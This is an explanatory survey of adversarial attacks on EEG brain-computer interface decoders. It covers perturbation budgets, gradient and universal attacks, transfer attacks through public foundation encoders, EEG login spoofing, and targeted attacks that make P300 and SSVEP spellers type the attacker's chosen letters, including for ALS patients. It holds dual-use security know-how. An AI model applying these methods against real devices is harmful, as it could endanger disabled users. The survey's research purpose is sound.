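# Adversarial attacks and security failures in machine-learning neural decoders

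## How a neural decoder works and where it can be attacked

A neural decoder is a model that maps recorded brain activity to a command, a label or an estimate, such as the letter a person wants to type, the direction in which a wheelchair should turn, or a warning that a seizure is about to begin. Most decoders work inside a brain-computer interface (BCI), a system that records brain activity, decodes it and acts on the result. For people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that gradually paralyses the body, a BCI speller may be the only way to communicate without using muscles, as Wu, Xu and colleagues noted in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Physiological Computing* (2021).

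Concern about the security of such devices predates most of the research on it. Denning, Matsuoka and Kohno (2009), in *Neurosecurity*, gave the term a working definition, "a version of computer science security principles and methods applied to neural engineering". Writing about implants, they argued that good engineering practice, medical trials and ethical review did nothing to stop someone who set out to alter, block or eavesdrop on neural signals. But Justin Williams, a neural engineer not involved in the research, said in the University of Wisconsin's *The next hacking frontier* that the devices then available were not susceptible to attack, though he agreed that security had to advance with the technology.

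The decoder itself became a target ten years later. *On the Vulnerability of CNN Classifiers in EEG-Based BCIs* (Zhang and Wu, 2019) was the first study of adversarial attacks on neural networks that decode scalp recordings. In offline tests, changes barely visible on a plot could push accuracy below chance. In July 2026, Bagley, Rose and colleagues, in *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods*, still judged the amount of neurosecurity research worryingly low for the scope of the threats.

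### One trial, from scalp to command

In one widely used public dataset, nine people imagined moving the left hand, the right hand, the feet or the tongue. In each attempt, called a trial, a cue appeared and the person imagined the movement. Electroencephalography (EEG) measured voltage at 22 electrodes on the scalp 250 times a second.

Software then cleans the recording. In *EEGNet*, Lawhern, Solon and colleagues (2016) resampled it to 128 measurements a second, filtered it to frequencies between 4 and 40 hertz, and kept only the two seconds that begin half a second after the cue. This reduces each trial to a grid of 22 channels by 256 time points, or 5,632 numbers.

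The system uses this grid to compute features, quantities that should differ between the four movements, such as the strength of a rhythm over one side of the head. A classifier turns the features into a score for each movement, and the movement with the highest score becomes the command. In a working BCI, the user then perceives the result, such as the cursor moving or the chair turning, and that changes the brain activity that the electrodes record next. Engineers call this a closed loop. In some implants, the output is electrical stimulation of the brain.

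Most security studies don't follow an attack through to the command. In an offline study, researchers feed stored trials to a decoder and count its errors. A simulated study adds a model of the device or the user. A person uses the BCI during the attack only in a live study.

### What the electrodes pick up

Electrodes differ in how close they get to the neurons that produce the signal. Microelectrodes inside the cortex detect the firing of individual neurons, but only of those nearby. Electrocorticography places electrodes under the skull and records a cleaner signal than EEG, over a wider range of frequencies. Both need surgery. *EEG-based Brain-Computer Interfaces (BCIs)* (Gu, Cao and colleagues, 2020) attributes the popularity of scalp EEG to its low risk, portability and millisecond timing, although EEG shows only roughly where in the brain a signal arose. The commercial products it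 lists range from a one-channel Bluetooth headset to laboratory systems with 256 channels. Nearly all the attack research concerns EEG, and its results may not apply to implants.

Three EEG signals recur throughout that research:

- **Motor imagery.** When a person imagines moving a hand, rhythms at roughly 8–12 and 18–26 hertz weaken over the movement area on the opposite side of the brain. The effect is faint and varies from person to person, so users have traditionally needed training, and calibration sessions of around 20 minutes.
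- **The P300 response.** About 300 milliseconds after a rare stimulus that the person is watching for, the voltage over the back of the head rises. A P300 speller shows a grid of letters and flashes its rows and columns; the row and the column that evoke the largest response cross at the chosen letter.
- **The steady-state visual evoked potential (SSVEP).** A light that flickers at a fixed rate makes the visual cortex oscillate at the same rate. An SSVEP speller gives each character its own flicker frequency and looks for that frequency in the EEG. Some of its decoders need no training data at all.

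### From spatial filters to foundation models

The classical decoder for motor imagery combines two hand-built steps, both of which researchers can inspect. Common spatial patterns (CSP) finds weighted mixtures of electrode signals whose power differs as much as possible between trials of two imagined movements. The weights w make the ratio wᵀΣ₁w / wᵀΣ₂w very large or very small, where Σ₁ and Σ₂ are the average covariance matrices of the channels for the two movements. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) then compares a weighted sum of the resulting features with a threshold.

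EEGNet, a compact neural network from Lawhern and colleagues, learns similar steps from data. Its first layer learns filters over time that act as frequency filters. The next layer learns a set of electrode weights for each frequency filter, much as band-by-band CSP does. Later layers summarise the result over time, mix the summaries and produce the class scores. The version with eight frequency filters has 1,716 adjustable parameters on the motor-imagery data, compared with 152,219 for DeepConvNet, another general-purpose network. On trials from people whose data it had trained on, EEGNet performed about as well as band-by-band CSP.

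EEG foundation models are far larger. The six models tested in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) have between 3 and 69 million parameters. Developers pre-train them on many recordings from different people, devices and tasks, usually by hiding part of the signal and training the model to fill in the gap. The pre-trained part, or encoder, turns a recording into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. For a particular task, developers attach a small output layer called the task head. They can train only the head and leave the encoder frozen (linear probing) or adjust the whole model (full fine-tuning).

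Larger models have not clearly outperformed smaller ones. *EEG-FM-Compass* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 open foundation models with older methods on 13 datasets. The figures below are balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged across classes) for four-class motor imagery, where guessing gives 25%.

| Decoder | Trained on other people | Trained on a few trials from the same person |
|---|---|---|
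| CSP with LDA | 38% | 61% |
| EEGNet | 45% | 50% |
| CBraMod, a foundation model, fully fine-tuned | 53% | about 50% |

The large model did better at decoding people it had not been trained on, and the older hand-built method did better when the decoder had fewer than 30 examples per movement from the user. CBraMod's score on new people fell from 53% to 41% when its encoder was frozen. Across the benchmark, full fine-tuning gave significantly better results than a frozen encoder for nine of the 12 models. Foundation models compared more favorably with specialist methods in *OmniEEG-Bench* (2026), where most beat both task-specific baselines after full fine-tuning, though only five beat the better baseline when frozen. Part of the difference may be that Liu and colleagues compared the foundation models with eight specialist methods rather than two.

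### Why the models are fragile

The brain's signal in a scalp recording is weak. The skull and scalp attenuate and smear it, and eye blinks, muscle activity, fatigue and electrical noise in the room obscure it further. In a P300 task, Zhang and Wu averaged ten responses to the same image before decoding, which raised EEGNet's balanced accuracy on clean data from 72% to 97%. Averaging slows a BCI, so designers cannot use it freely.

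Training data are also scarce, because every labelled trial takes a volunteer's time. Of the four datasets on which Lawhern and colleagues tested EEGNet, two had about 300 trials per person and none had much more than 2,000. The signals vary between people and over time, because brains differ, electrodes sit in slightly different places each day, and their contact with the skin and the wearer's state change. In Zhang and Wu's tests, EEGNet decoded motor imagery with 67% accuracy when it had trained on data from the same person and 45% when it had not.

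A model fitted to a few noisy examples can easily come to depend on patterns that separated the classes in those recordings but have little to do with the movement or the stimulus. This is a plausible but unestablished reason for its sensitivity to small changes, and Zhang and Wu wrote that adversarial examples needed more theory. Some of the sensitivity, though, follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose a decoder computes its score as a weighted sum of the 5,632 numbers in a trial, with weights of equal size w, some positive and some negative. Random changes of size ε mostly cancel and typically shift the score by about √5,632 × εw, or 75εw. If each change has the sign that pushes the score the same way, they add up to a shift of 5,632εw, 75 times larger. Neural networks are not weighted sums, but they often behave much like them for small changes to the input.

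A decoder that copes with ordinary noise may still fail against an adversary. Zhang and Wu checked this by adding random noise of the same size as their adversarial perturbations, and accuracy hardly changed. *Beyond Accuracy*, a benchmark, trained models on clean recordings and then corrupted the test data, for instance by removing channels. Such benchmarks measure resistance to faults, and a model may do well on them and still have no defence against a deliberate attack.

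### Where an attacker could enter

López Bernal, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues (2020), in *Security in Brain-Computer Interfaces*, divided the work of a BCI into five phases and catalogued the attacks on each. Bagley and colleagues later extended the map to supply chains, chips and cloud servers. Put together and simplified, the two surveys give this picture:

| Stage | What happens | Possible interference |
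|---|---|---|
| Brain activity | The user imagines a movement or watches a stimulus | Misleading images or sounds that provoke a response |
| Recording | Electrodes and electronics measure voltage | Tampered hardware or firmware; false signals |
| Processing and transfer | Software filters the data and sends them to a phone, computer or cloud server | Interception or alteration on the way |
| Decoding | The model produces a label or command | Altered inputs, corrupted training data, extraction of private information |
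| Application and feedback | A device acts and the user perceives the result | Malicious software; altered commands or feedback |

Zhang and Wu placed their attack between processing and decoding. They assumed that an intruder had already reached that point and did not break into a device themselves. They considered the assumption realistic because many systems transmit processed EEG to another machine. Much of the later literature makes a similar assumption, so its results about the model provide little evidence of how hard the break-in would be.

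An evasion attack changes the input to a trained model without changing the model itself. A poisoning attack alters the training data and may plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Privacy attacks extract information from recordings or models, and don't have to change any output. They may link a recording to the person it came from (re-identification) or work out whether someone's data helped to train a model (membership inference). In computer security terms, evasion and poisoning threaten integrity, the assurance that nobody has tampered with information, while privacy attacks threaten confidentiality. A loss of integrity or of availability, whether the system works when its user needs it, can put the user in physical danger. In an example from Wu and colleagues, an implant stimulates the brain to stop seizures, and an attacker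 might drain its battery by fooling its seizure detector.

### Threat models and the perturbation budget

A threat model describes what an attacker knows, can access and wants. The attacker may want to cause any error (a non-targeted attack) or a particular output, such as a chosen letter (a targeted attack). A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters. Outsiders rarely do, but this gives designers a worst case to test against. A black-box attacker doesn't know them but, in Zhang and Wu's usage, can submit inputs and observe the outputs, as a customer who buys the product could. They reserved "gray-box" for an attacker who knows the training data but not the model.

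Attackers without access to a model can sometimes use a transfer attack, in which they prepare the altered input on a substitute model and rely on the target to make the same mistake. Foundation models make a substitute easier to find, because developers publish the encoder and keep only their adapted version private. *SW-ProxyCE* (2026) studied an attacker who has full knowledge of the public encoder and a few labelled recordings from the same task, but cannot inspect or query the private model. The altered inputs still transferred to the private model in offline tests on three EEG tasks.

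Timing also limits live attacks. According to Wu and colleagues, the earliest attacks needed a different perturbation for every trial and every channel. They also needed the trial's exact start time, and the complete trial before they could compute the perturbation. A researcher working from a saved recording has this information, but a live attacker would have to alter the signal before the trial ended.

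The perturbation budget, written ε, limits how much an attacker may change. In Zhang and Wu's definition, if x(c,t) is the original value on channel c at time t and x̃(c,t) the altered one, then

|x̃(c,t) − x(c,t)| ≤ ε for every channel and every time point.

An adversarial perturbation is a change to the signal, within the limit ε, chosen to make the model err. The units of ε depend on how the signal is prepared. They are standard deviations of each channel if a team rescales the channels before decoding, and microvolts if it uses raw voltages. The same value of ε in two studies can therefore mean quite different changes to the signal.

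### Reading the results

A decoder's accuracy has to be compared with chance, which is 50% for two equally likely classes and 25% for four. If an attack lowers accuracy to chance, the decoder's output no longer carries information about the correct class. Accuracy well below chance means the perturbation is pushing the decoder toward wrong answers, which noise alone would not do.

Accuracy is misleading when one class is much more common than the other. In Lawhern and colleagues' P300 dataset, trials without the target outnumbered those with it by 5.6 to 1, so a decoder that always predicted "no target" would be right 85% of the time. Its balanced accuracy would be 50%, because it would get every trial of one class right and every trial of the other wrong. For targeted attacks, researchers often report a success rate, which is the share of trials that the decoder assigns to the attacker's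 chosen class. Some count only the trials that the decoder classified correctly before the attack, which changes the rate.

The split between training and test data can also affect how damaging an attack appears. Zhang and Wu shuffled each person's trials before dividing them, so a test trial could come from moments after a training trial. Lawhern and colleagues held out whole blocks of the session, which is a harder test and closer to real use. A shuffled split may inflate clean accuracy, which would make the drop under attack look larger than it would be in practice.

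Many studies report the size of a perturbation as a signal-to-perturbation ratio in decibels, which is ten times the base-ten logarithm of the signal's power divided by the perturbation's power. A higher ratio means a smaller perturbation relative to the signal. At 20 decibels, the perturbation has a hundredth of the signal's power and a tenth of its amplitude. Zhang and Wu's perturbations had ratios of about 20 to 26 decibels. To calculate these, they had to treat the original EEG as pure signal, although much of any scalp recording is background activity and noise. A perturbation that is tiny compared with the whole recording may be much closer in size to the brain response that the decoder has to find.

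## Small signal changes that alter the decoded command

Let x be a recorded trial and f the trained decoder, so that f(x) is the command it outputs. An evasion attack is a search for a change δ that meets two conditions:

f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), and |δ(c,t)| ≤ ε for every channel c and time point t.

The second condition is the perturbation budget. An attacker who wants a particular command k replaces the first condition with f(x + δ) = k. Zhang and Wu's version of the first condition requires the output to differ from the correct label rather than from the decoder's original output. The two versions agree when the original output was correct, but when it was wrong, a changed output may be the correct one.

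### Why the gradient finds such changes

To change the command, δ has to close the gap between the highest class score and another one. The attacker therefore needs to know which way to move each of the thousands of numbers in a trial, and the model's gradient supplies this. The gradient is a list with one entry per input number. Each entry gives the rate at which the decoder's error rises when that number rises slightly. If L is the error and gᵢ are the entries, then for small changes

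L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + Σ gᵢδᵢ.

If every |δᵢ| is at most ε, the sum reaches its maximum of ε Σ|gᵢ| when each δᵢ has size ε and the same sign as gᵢ. With random signs, the sum's typical size is only ε √(Σgᵢ²). If all the gᵢ are equal in size, the maximum is 75 times the typical size, as in the weighted sum described earlier.

That factor is an upper limit. If only a few entries are large, it falls towards 1 and random noise does nearly as much harm. The decoders most vulnerable to a gradient attack are therefore those that add up many faint cues across electrodes and time, as most EEG decoders must. Defenders can use the same gradient to produce examples for adversarial training, which a later section covers.

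### The first tests on EEG networks

Zhang and Wu ran offline tests on three convolutional networks: EEGNet, the larger and deeper DeepCNN, and ShallowCNN, which imitates band-by-band CSP. The data came from three tasks: motor imagery, the P300 response, and the error-related response, a signal that appears after users get feedback that something went wrong.

The table gives each network's balanced accuracy on four-class motor imagery (chance is 25%) after training on the same person's data. In the gray-box columns, the attacker built a substitute network from the target's training data. The last column gives the range across substitutes whose design differed from the target's.

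| Target | Clean | Random noise | White-box | Gray-box, same design | Gray-box, other design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEGNet | 67% | 66% | 16% | 23% | 36–48% |
| DeepCNN | 53% | 52% | 26% | 38% | 36–51% |
| ShallowCNN | 75% | 72% | 17% | 23% | 56–62% |

Two of the three networks fell well below chance in the white-box test. Zhang and Wu's attack used the decoder's own output in place of the correct labels, and it worked even where that output was often wrong. On people outside the training data, the accuracy of all three networks fell from 45–47% to 24–26%. For the P300, EEGNet's accuracy fell from 79% to 22%, where chance is 50%.

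In the black-box test, the target network had trained on seven of the nine people in the motor-imagery data, and the attacker had only recordings from the other two and the target's outputs for them. EEGNet's accuracy fell from 56% to between 23% and 30%, depending on the substitute network. DeepCNN's fell from 52% to 44–45%, and ShallowCNN's from 62% to 45–54%. Attacks were generally weaker when the attacker knew less, but how much weaker varied a lot between networks.

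Attacks sharply reduced accuracy even when the decoder averaged repeated responses or worked from a spectrogram, a picture of how the signal's frequencies change over time. EEGNet's balanced accuracy fell from 97% to 3% when the attacker altered the average of ten P300 responses, and to 30% when the attacker altered each response before averaging. For motor imagery, the accuracy of a network that used spectrograms fell from 74% to 21%.

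### Why an attack on one model works on another

A transfer attack depends on two models having learned to rely on similar patterns. Zhang and Wu found some evidence for this in the P300 data, where the perturbations computed from EEGNet and DeepCNN were both concentrated at low frequencies, while those from ShallowCNN were spread across the spectrum. Attacks on EEGNet were also more effective with DeepCNN as the substitute, reducing its accuracy from 79% to 30%, compared with 65% when ShallowCNN was used.

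If transfer depended only on how similar two models are, it should work about equally well in both directions, but it often works better in one. In the motor-imagery tests, perturbations computed from ShallowCNN lowered EEGNet's score by 31 points, while those computed from EEGNet lowered ShallowCNN's by 13. Zhang and Wu cited the same objection to the similarity theory from research on other neural networks and left the theory open.

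### Decoders that estimate a quantity

Some decoders output a number, such as how drowsy a driver is, so there is no boundary between classes to cross. In *White-Box Target Attack for EEG-Based BCI Regression Problems*, Meng, Lin and colleagues (2019) therefore defined the attack as finding the smallest change that raises the estimate g(x) by at least a chosen amount.

Researchers attacked two decoders by making small changes to recordings from 15 people in a driving experiment and 17 in a reaction-time test. One decoder was ridge regression, a weighted sum fitted with a penalty on large weights, and the other was a small neural network. The changes were meant to raise every estimate by 0.2, and nearly 100% of attempts succeeded for both decoders and both tasks. Random noise of about the same total size never succeeded. In one driving test, the network's average drowsiness estimate rose from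 0.37 to 0.57. Changes computed from one decoder also worked on the other.

The 0.2 shift is close to the decoders' typical error without any attack, which was about 0.21 on drivers they hadn't trained on. But the attack pushes every estimate the same way, so averaging over time won't remove it. Meng and colleagues pushed estimates only upward, whereas the accident they warned about would require a downward push, so that the system rates a drowsy driver as alert. They treated the two directions as mathematically interchangeable.

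### One change for every trial

All of these attacks compute a new perturbation for each trial. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for CNN Classifiers in EEG-Based BCIs*, asked whether a single fixed perturbation v could do the job. Their condition, with the size of v limited as before, was

(1/n) Σ 1[f(xᵢ + v) ≠ f(xᵢ)] ≥ r,

where the left side is the share of n trials whose output changes and r is the share the attacker wants.

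A single waveform can disturb trials that differ greatly from one another. If a decoder computes a weighted sum, the gradient is the same list of weights for every trial, so a perturbation that raises one trial's score raises them all. A neural network has the same weakness to the extent that it behaves like a weighted sum.

In white-box tests on held-out trials, one fixed perturbation per network cut the accuracy of all three motor-imagery networks from 50–74% to 25–26%, which is chance. On the P300 task, balanced accuracy fell from 75–79% to 50–51%, also chance, because the perturbations drove nearly every trial into the rarer class, so the output stopped depending on what the user was looking at. Perturbations fitted to each trial had pushed balanced accuracy below chance, since they can systematically reverse the answer, but these universal perturbations did not.

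Random noise was a less clear control than in the earlier study. Liu and colleagues allowed a motor-imagery perturbation four times larger than Zhang and Wu had, and random noise within that limit alone lowered EEGNet's accuracy from 61% to 48%. The contrast with the attack is much clearer on the P300 task, where noise had little effect.

Perturbations generated using neural networks also affected some older decoders that don't use them. A motor-imagery decoder built on common spatial patterns (CSP) scored 58% on clean data. The smallest perturbations lowered its score to between 42% and 52%, while noise of the same size lowered it only to 57%. At the largest size, noise alone lowered the score to 27%, and the attack lowered it no further. A classical decoder of the error-related response barely changed at any size.

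### Simple decoders fail too

Transferred perturbations are a weak test of classical decoders because they were built to fool other models. Bindra (2026), in *When Certificates Fail*, used perturbations found by following gradients over many small steps to attack EEGNet, CSP with LDA, and filter-bank CSP (FBCSP) with LDA, which applies CSP band by band. The data came from BCI Competition IV 2a, the nine-person motor-imagery dataset described earlier. Each decoder was trained on a person's first session and attacked on a separate evaluation session.

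| Decoder | Clean accuracy | Loss at ε = 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEGNet | 59% | 6 points | 11 | 26 | 42 | 56 |
| CSP with LDA | 59% | 7 points | 13 | 33 | 52 | 58 |
| FBCSP with LDA | 62% | 5 points | 9 | 24 | 43 | 59 |

Chance is 25%, so CSP with LDA had no useful accuracy left at a budget of 0.25. The other two decoders still reached about 34% and 37% at that budget, but fell below chance at 0.50. The classical decoders were simple and easy to inspect, but this did not protect them, and the simplest of the three did worst. This may be because CSP looks for a large power ratio between movements, which it can get from a mixture of electrodes that has very little power during one of them. A small added signal then changes the power of that mixture by a large proportion.

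To check the set-up, Bindra shuffled the training labels, and average accuracy on clean data fell to 22%, close to chance. The decoders' accuracy before the attack therefore reflected real information about the movements. A mathematical robustness certificate for EEGNet stayed valid at every budget, a problem covered in the later discussion of certification.

These losses are much smaller than Zhang and Wu's at the same nominal budget. At ε = 0.05, EEGNet lost 51 points in Zhang and Wu's within-person test and 6 in Bindra's, on recordings from the same nine people. The two studies scaled the signals and divided the sessions differently, and no one has worked out how much each choice contributes to the gap. The gap is therefore not evidence that decoders have become more robust.

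Ordinary disturbances also reduced accuracy substantially in Bindra's tests. Strong random noise lowered EEGNet's accuracy by 31 points, and silencing half the signal's channels lowered it by 29. Weaker noise lowered it by less than 3 points. An adversary has a clear advantage over random disturbances when perturbations are small. Larger changes make accuracy collapse whether or not they are adversarial, so low accuracy is weaker evidence of a security flaw.

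### Public encoders and private models

*SW-ProxyCE*, from August 2026, measured how much building on a public encoder exposes private decoders to attack. The attacker could not query the decoders and had 20 labelled recordings per class.

The tests covered four-class motor imagery (25% accuracy by chance), three emotions evoked by film clips (33%) and epileptic seizure detection (50%). Each private decoder used one of three general encoders, either frozen or fully fine-tuned. The table gives the decoders' balanced accuracy, before and after the attack, on people who were not in their training data.

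| Task | Encoder | Frozen encoder | Fully fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor imagery | LaBraM | 48% → 24% | 52% → 37% |
| | Neuro-GPT | 41% → 16% | 55% → 39% |
| | CBraMod | 45% → 13% | 54% → 47% |
| Emotion | LaBraM | 54% → 33% | 55% → 48% |
| | Neuro-GPT | 46% → 24% | 53% → 48% |
| | CBraMod | 52% → 36% | 53% → 45% |
| Seizure detection | LaBraM | 56% → 31% | 59% → 49% |
| | Neuro-GPT | 65% → 7% | 68% → 63% |
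| | CBraMod | 54% → 34% | 59% → 53% |

Across all tests, including those on people in the training data, the attack lowered accuracy by an average of 32 points for frozen encoders and 14 points for fine-tuned ones. Random noise of the same size usually had very little effect. Fine-tuning helps because it moves the private model away from the public one, so a perturbation computed on the public encoder works less well against it. It didn't help with MIRepNet, a fourth encoder, which was pre-trained specifically for motor imagery. The accuracy of fully fine-tuned MIRepNet decoders fell from 58% to 10% on new people and from 70% to 11% on people in the training data.

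In the main tests, the attacker's labelled examples came from the same dataset as the private decoder's training data, though from different trials. This assumption favours the attacker. In a further test on motor imagery, the examples came from one person in a different dataset, recorded with different equipment. The attack still lowered the six decoders' scores by 7 to 32 points, with an average of 17.

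A more serious limitation of the method as a model of a real attack is that it uses the correct label of the trial under attack. Someone interfering with a working BCI would not know which movement the user was imagining and would have to guess. Access to the label also helps explain how accuracy could fall to 7% on a two-class task. The results are best read as a worst-case measure of how much weakness models inherit from the public encoder they are built on, and that measure is large.

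### Logging in with brain signals

Some researchers have proposed using brain activity as a password. The user first records several trials, from which the system computes a template. At login, the system compares a new recording with the template and accepts the user if the match is close enough. An attacker tries to log in as someone else, so the relevant measure is the false acceptance rate, the share of such attempts that succeed. Wu and colleagues describe an early attack by Maiorana and colleagues, in which the attacker saw the system's matching scores and adjusted an artificial signal until the system accepted it.

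Tapal and Bagley (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Neural Biomarker Identification Systems*, tested a more limited attacker, who had a stolen EEG recording from any person and learned only whether the system accepted each attempt. Software tried eight kinds of alteration, up to 1,000 times per session, and gradually favoured those that worked best with the least change to the signal. The study, published in September 2026, ran offline on six public datasets. People watched rapidly flashing images or letters in two datasets, imagined hand movements in two, and rested in two. The researchers set the acceptance threshold so that the system would reject about one in ten genuine attempts.

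| What people did while recording | False acceptance, recording unaltered | False acceptance, recording altered |
|---|---|---|
| Watched flashing images or letters | 10–11% | 14–16% |
| Rested | 81–90% | 76–86% |
| Imagined hand movements | 0–7% | 0–5% |

The resting-state systems accepted most unaltered recordings of the wrong person, and altering the recordings made acceptance slightly less likely. They also accepted 46% of recordings of people they had never enrolled, made during a different task. Tapal and Bagley attribute these failures to the resting signal. Its pattern of correlations between electrodes varies about as much within one person from moment to moment as it does between people, so no threshold separates people well. Two other kinds of classifier had the same problem, and the researchers advise against using resting EEG for authentication.

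The adaptive attack made a clear difference only against the flashing-image systems, where it added just three to five points. Another classifier seemed to stop the attack completely on these data, but it also rejected 52% of genuine attempts in one dataset and 79% in the other. Much of its apparent strength therefore came from rejecting most attempts, genuine or not.

Motor imagery held up best, except against an attack that trained a neural network to generate the alterations. That attack reached 11% on one of the two datasets, mostly because of six of the 20 people. These results don't show that identity is harder to fake than a movement command, because the earlier attacks on movement decoders mostly used the model's gradient, while here the attacker had little more than a yes-or-no answer. Tapal and Bagley did not test an attacker with full access to the system, which they named as the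 next step.

### What digital access leaves out

Most of these studies assume, as Zhang and Wu do, that an attacker already has access to the signal between processing and decoding. Wu and colleagues argue that an attacker could gain this access, citing other researchers who intercepted and altered data sent from a consumer EEG headset to another device. A later section covers whether an attacker could also tamper with the signal through the electrodes or the stimulus.

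Digital access also gives the attacker unrealistically fine control. Someone interfering from outside the headset can't easily control 22 channels independently from moment to moment, and the amplifier and filters would change any signal they added. Liu and colleagues tested one part of this by requiring their universal perturbation to be identical on every channel. For motor imagery, EEGNet's accuracy still dropped from 61% to 37%, but ShallowCNN stayed at 74% and DeepCNN at about 50%. The unrestricted perturbation had reduced both to chance, so a large part of its effect came from differences between channels.

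Live attacks also have the timing problem described earlier, which researchers who attacked spellers had to solve too. Preparing a universal perturbation in advance avoids this problem.

Researchers keep the perturbation budget ε small on the assumption that small changes will go unnoticed, and most support this by plotting a few trials before and after the change. Liu and colleagues suggested that neither a person nor a program might notice their changes, but a plot can't show whether a monitoring system would detect them. An intruder who can rewrite the signal might not need a subtle change. They could replay an old recording or replace the command, and a robust decoder would not defend against either.

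These tests were all run offline, with no one using a BCI, so their error counts don't include how a user would respond to a wrong command. A person whose wheelchair turns the wrong way can stop, try again or call for help. They might also become frustrated or tense, which changes the EEG and could make the next command harder to decode.

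## A speller made to write letters the user did not choose

Most of the attacks described so far aimed to make a decoder wrong in any way. In *Tiny noise, big mistakes*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020) tried to make two kinds of BCI speller output a character of the attacker's choice, whatever the user was trying to type. They tested classical decoders rather than neural networks because classical decoders dominate practical spellers, and they ran every test offline on public recordings.

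### How a P300 speller finds a letter

The P300 speller in the study shows 26 letters and 10 other symbols in a six-by-six grid. Each row and column flashes once per round, for 12 flashes in total. The two flashes that light up the character the user wants, one for its row and one for its column, should evoke a P300 response.

For each flash, the decoder estimates the probability that the following 0.6 seconds of EEG contain a P300. The software combines these estimates over repeated rounds to choose a row and a column. Fifteen rounds take 31.5 seconds per character.

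To make the speller type N, an attacker therefore only has to make the decoder detect a false P300 after the flashes of N's row and column, without imitating the brain activity of someone looking at N. Zhang and colleagues used the decoder's gradient and the user's own training recordings to compute a single waveform that, when added to the EEG after an ordinary flash, makes the decoder detect a P300. The same waveform works for all 36 characters, because the choice of flashes after which it is added determines the character. In one of their examples, the speller typed N when the user was spelling Y.

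### What happened to one user's letters

The main P300 recordings came from two people, A and B, who each wore 64 electrodes and spelled 85 characters for training and 100 for testing. The researchers attacked every test character 36 times, once for each character an attacker might want, for 3,600 attempts per person. As a control, they added random noise with the same energy as the attack.

| Person | Rounds per character | Correct, clean | Correct, random noise | User's character, under attack | Attacker's character, under attack |
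|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 64% | 65% | 7% | 83% |
| A | 10 | 85% | 84% | 5% | 90% |
| A | 15 | 91% | 92% | 4% | 95% |
| B | 5 | 79% | 79% | 11% | 71% |
| B | 10 | 91% | 89% | 6% | 86% |
| B | 15 | 93% | 91% | 5% | 91% |

With 15 rounds, the speller got 91% of user A's characters right on clean data and 92% with random noise. Under attack, it typed the character user A wanted 4% of the time and the character the attacker chose 95% of the time.

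The 4% overstates how much control A kept. The attempts cover all 36 possible targets, so in one attempt out of 36, or 2.8%, the attacker and A want the same character, and a successful attack counts as a success for both. Another set of results in the study confirms this, since for one patient the attacker succeeded 100% of the time and the user still scored 3%. The speller typed A's character in about 144 of the 3,600 attempts, and up to 100 of those were coincidences. It therefore typed A's character when the attacker wanted a different one in little more than 1% of attempts.

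The attack changed the signal only slightly. In the stretches of EEG that it altered, the signal-to-perturbation ratio was 21 decibels, so the perturbation had about 0.8% of the signal's power and 9% of its amplitude. Over the whole 31.5 seconds, most of which was unaltered, the ratio was 25.9 decibels, or about 0.3% of the power.

A small false response can be enough because the brain response that the decoder looks for is itself small beside the rest of the EEG. Repeated rounds, the usual remedy for a noisy signal, tend to cancel out the background activity, but they also help the attacker because the false response is identical each time and adds up. The attacker's success against A rose from 83% with five rounds to 95% with 15.

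### Matching a flicker

The SSVEP speller in the study shows 40 characters, each flickering at its own rate between 8 and 15.8 hertz, in 0.2-hertz steps. The visual cortex responds at the flicker rate and its multiples, and the speller must detect which of the 40 rates is present in that response.

It does this with canonical correlation analysis (CCA), a statistical method that looks for the strongest match between two sets of signals. For each candidate rate f, the decoder builds a reference R_f from pure waves at f and its multiples. It then compares a trial X with the reference:

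ρ(f) = the largest possible correlation between aᵀX and bᵀR_f,

where a is a set of weights on the electrodes and b is a set of weights on the reference waves. The speller types the character whose rate gives the highest ρ. The method needs no training, because it computes the weights afresh for every trial. This flexibility may be part of the weakness. The decoder searches for whichever mixture of electrodes best matches each rate, so a faint oscillation at the wrong rate can win if some mixture separates it from the background.

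Zhang and colleagues used the eight people with the best clean scores out of 35 in a public dataset. From 40 trials per person they computed one fixed perturbation waveform for each character, and tested these on the other 200 trials. Averaged over the eight people, the speller typed 87% of characters correctly on clean data and 86% with random noise added. Under attack it typed the user's character 22% of the time and the attacker's 80%. The 22% includes 2.5 points from trials in which the two characters happened to match. The signal was about 25 decibels stronger than the perturbation, which therefore had roughly 0.3% of the signal's power.

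Random noise is a weak control for this decoder, which looks for rhythms, so the researchers also tested a single oscillation at a frequency chosen at random from the speller's list, with about the same power as the attack. This lowered average accuracy to 68%, so part of the damage comes from adding any competing rhythm, and the rest comes from fitting the waveform to the person.

The attack worked less well on two of the eight people, with success rates of 58% and 17%. But when Zhang and colleagues tried the same waveforms on a more elaborate version of CCA that analyses several frequency bands, the attacker succeeded at least 90% of the time for everyone, including those two. The newer decoder was more accurate on clean data and coped better with the random oscillation, yet it was easier for the attacker to control. Zhang and colleagues did not explain why, but the result shows that a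 decoder's tolerance of interference is a poor guide to its security.

The user's intention was still detectable in the altered recording. In one person's altered trials, the speller chose the 13-hertz character, but the averaged signal at an electrode over the visual cortex still followed the 8-hertz flicker the person was watching. A monitor that looked for a second strong candidate character might notice such an attack. Zhang and colleagues checked the altered signals only by eye, comparing plots of single trials, averages and frequency spectra before and after the change.

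### Eight people with ALS

In a supplement, Zhang and colleagues repeated the P300 attack on eight-electrode recordings from eight people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS). The speller used 10 rounds per character, and the perturbation accounted for about 0.5–0.6% of the signal power in the stretches it altered.

| Person | Correct, clean | User's character, under attack | Attacker's character, under attack |
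|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 3% | 100% |
| 2 | 93% | 10% | 74% |
| 3 | 100% | 53% | 17% |
| 4 | 100% | 45% | 22% |
| 5 | 100% | 5% | 86% |
| 6 | 93% | 21% | 44% |
| 7 | 100% | 3% | 96% |
| 8 | 100% | 98% | 3% |

Wu (2021), in *EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces are Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks*, noted that the speller became almost useless for four of the eight patients. Among the other four, the attacker had no control over person 8's speller, since 3% is what chance alone would produce. For persons 3 and 4, the speller often typed a character that neither the user nor the attacker wanted.

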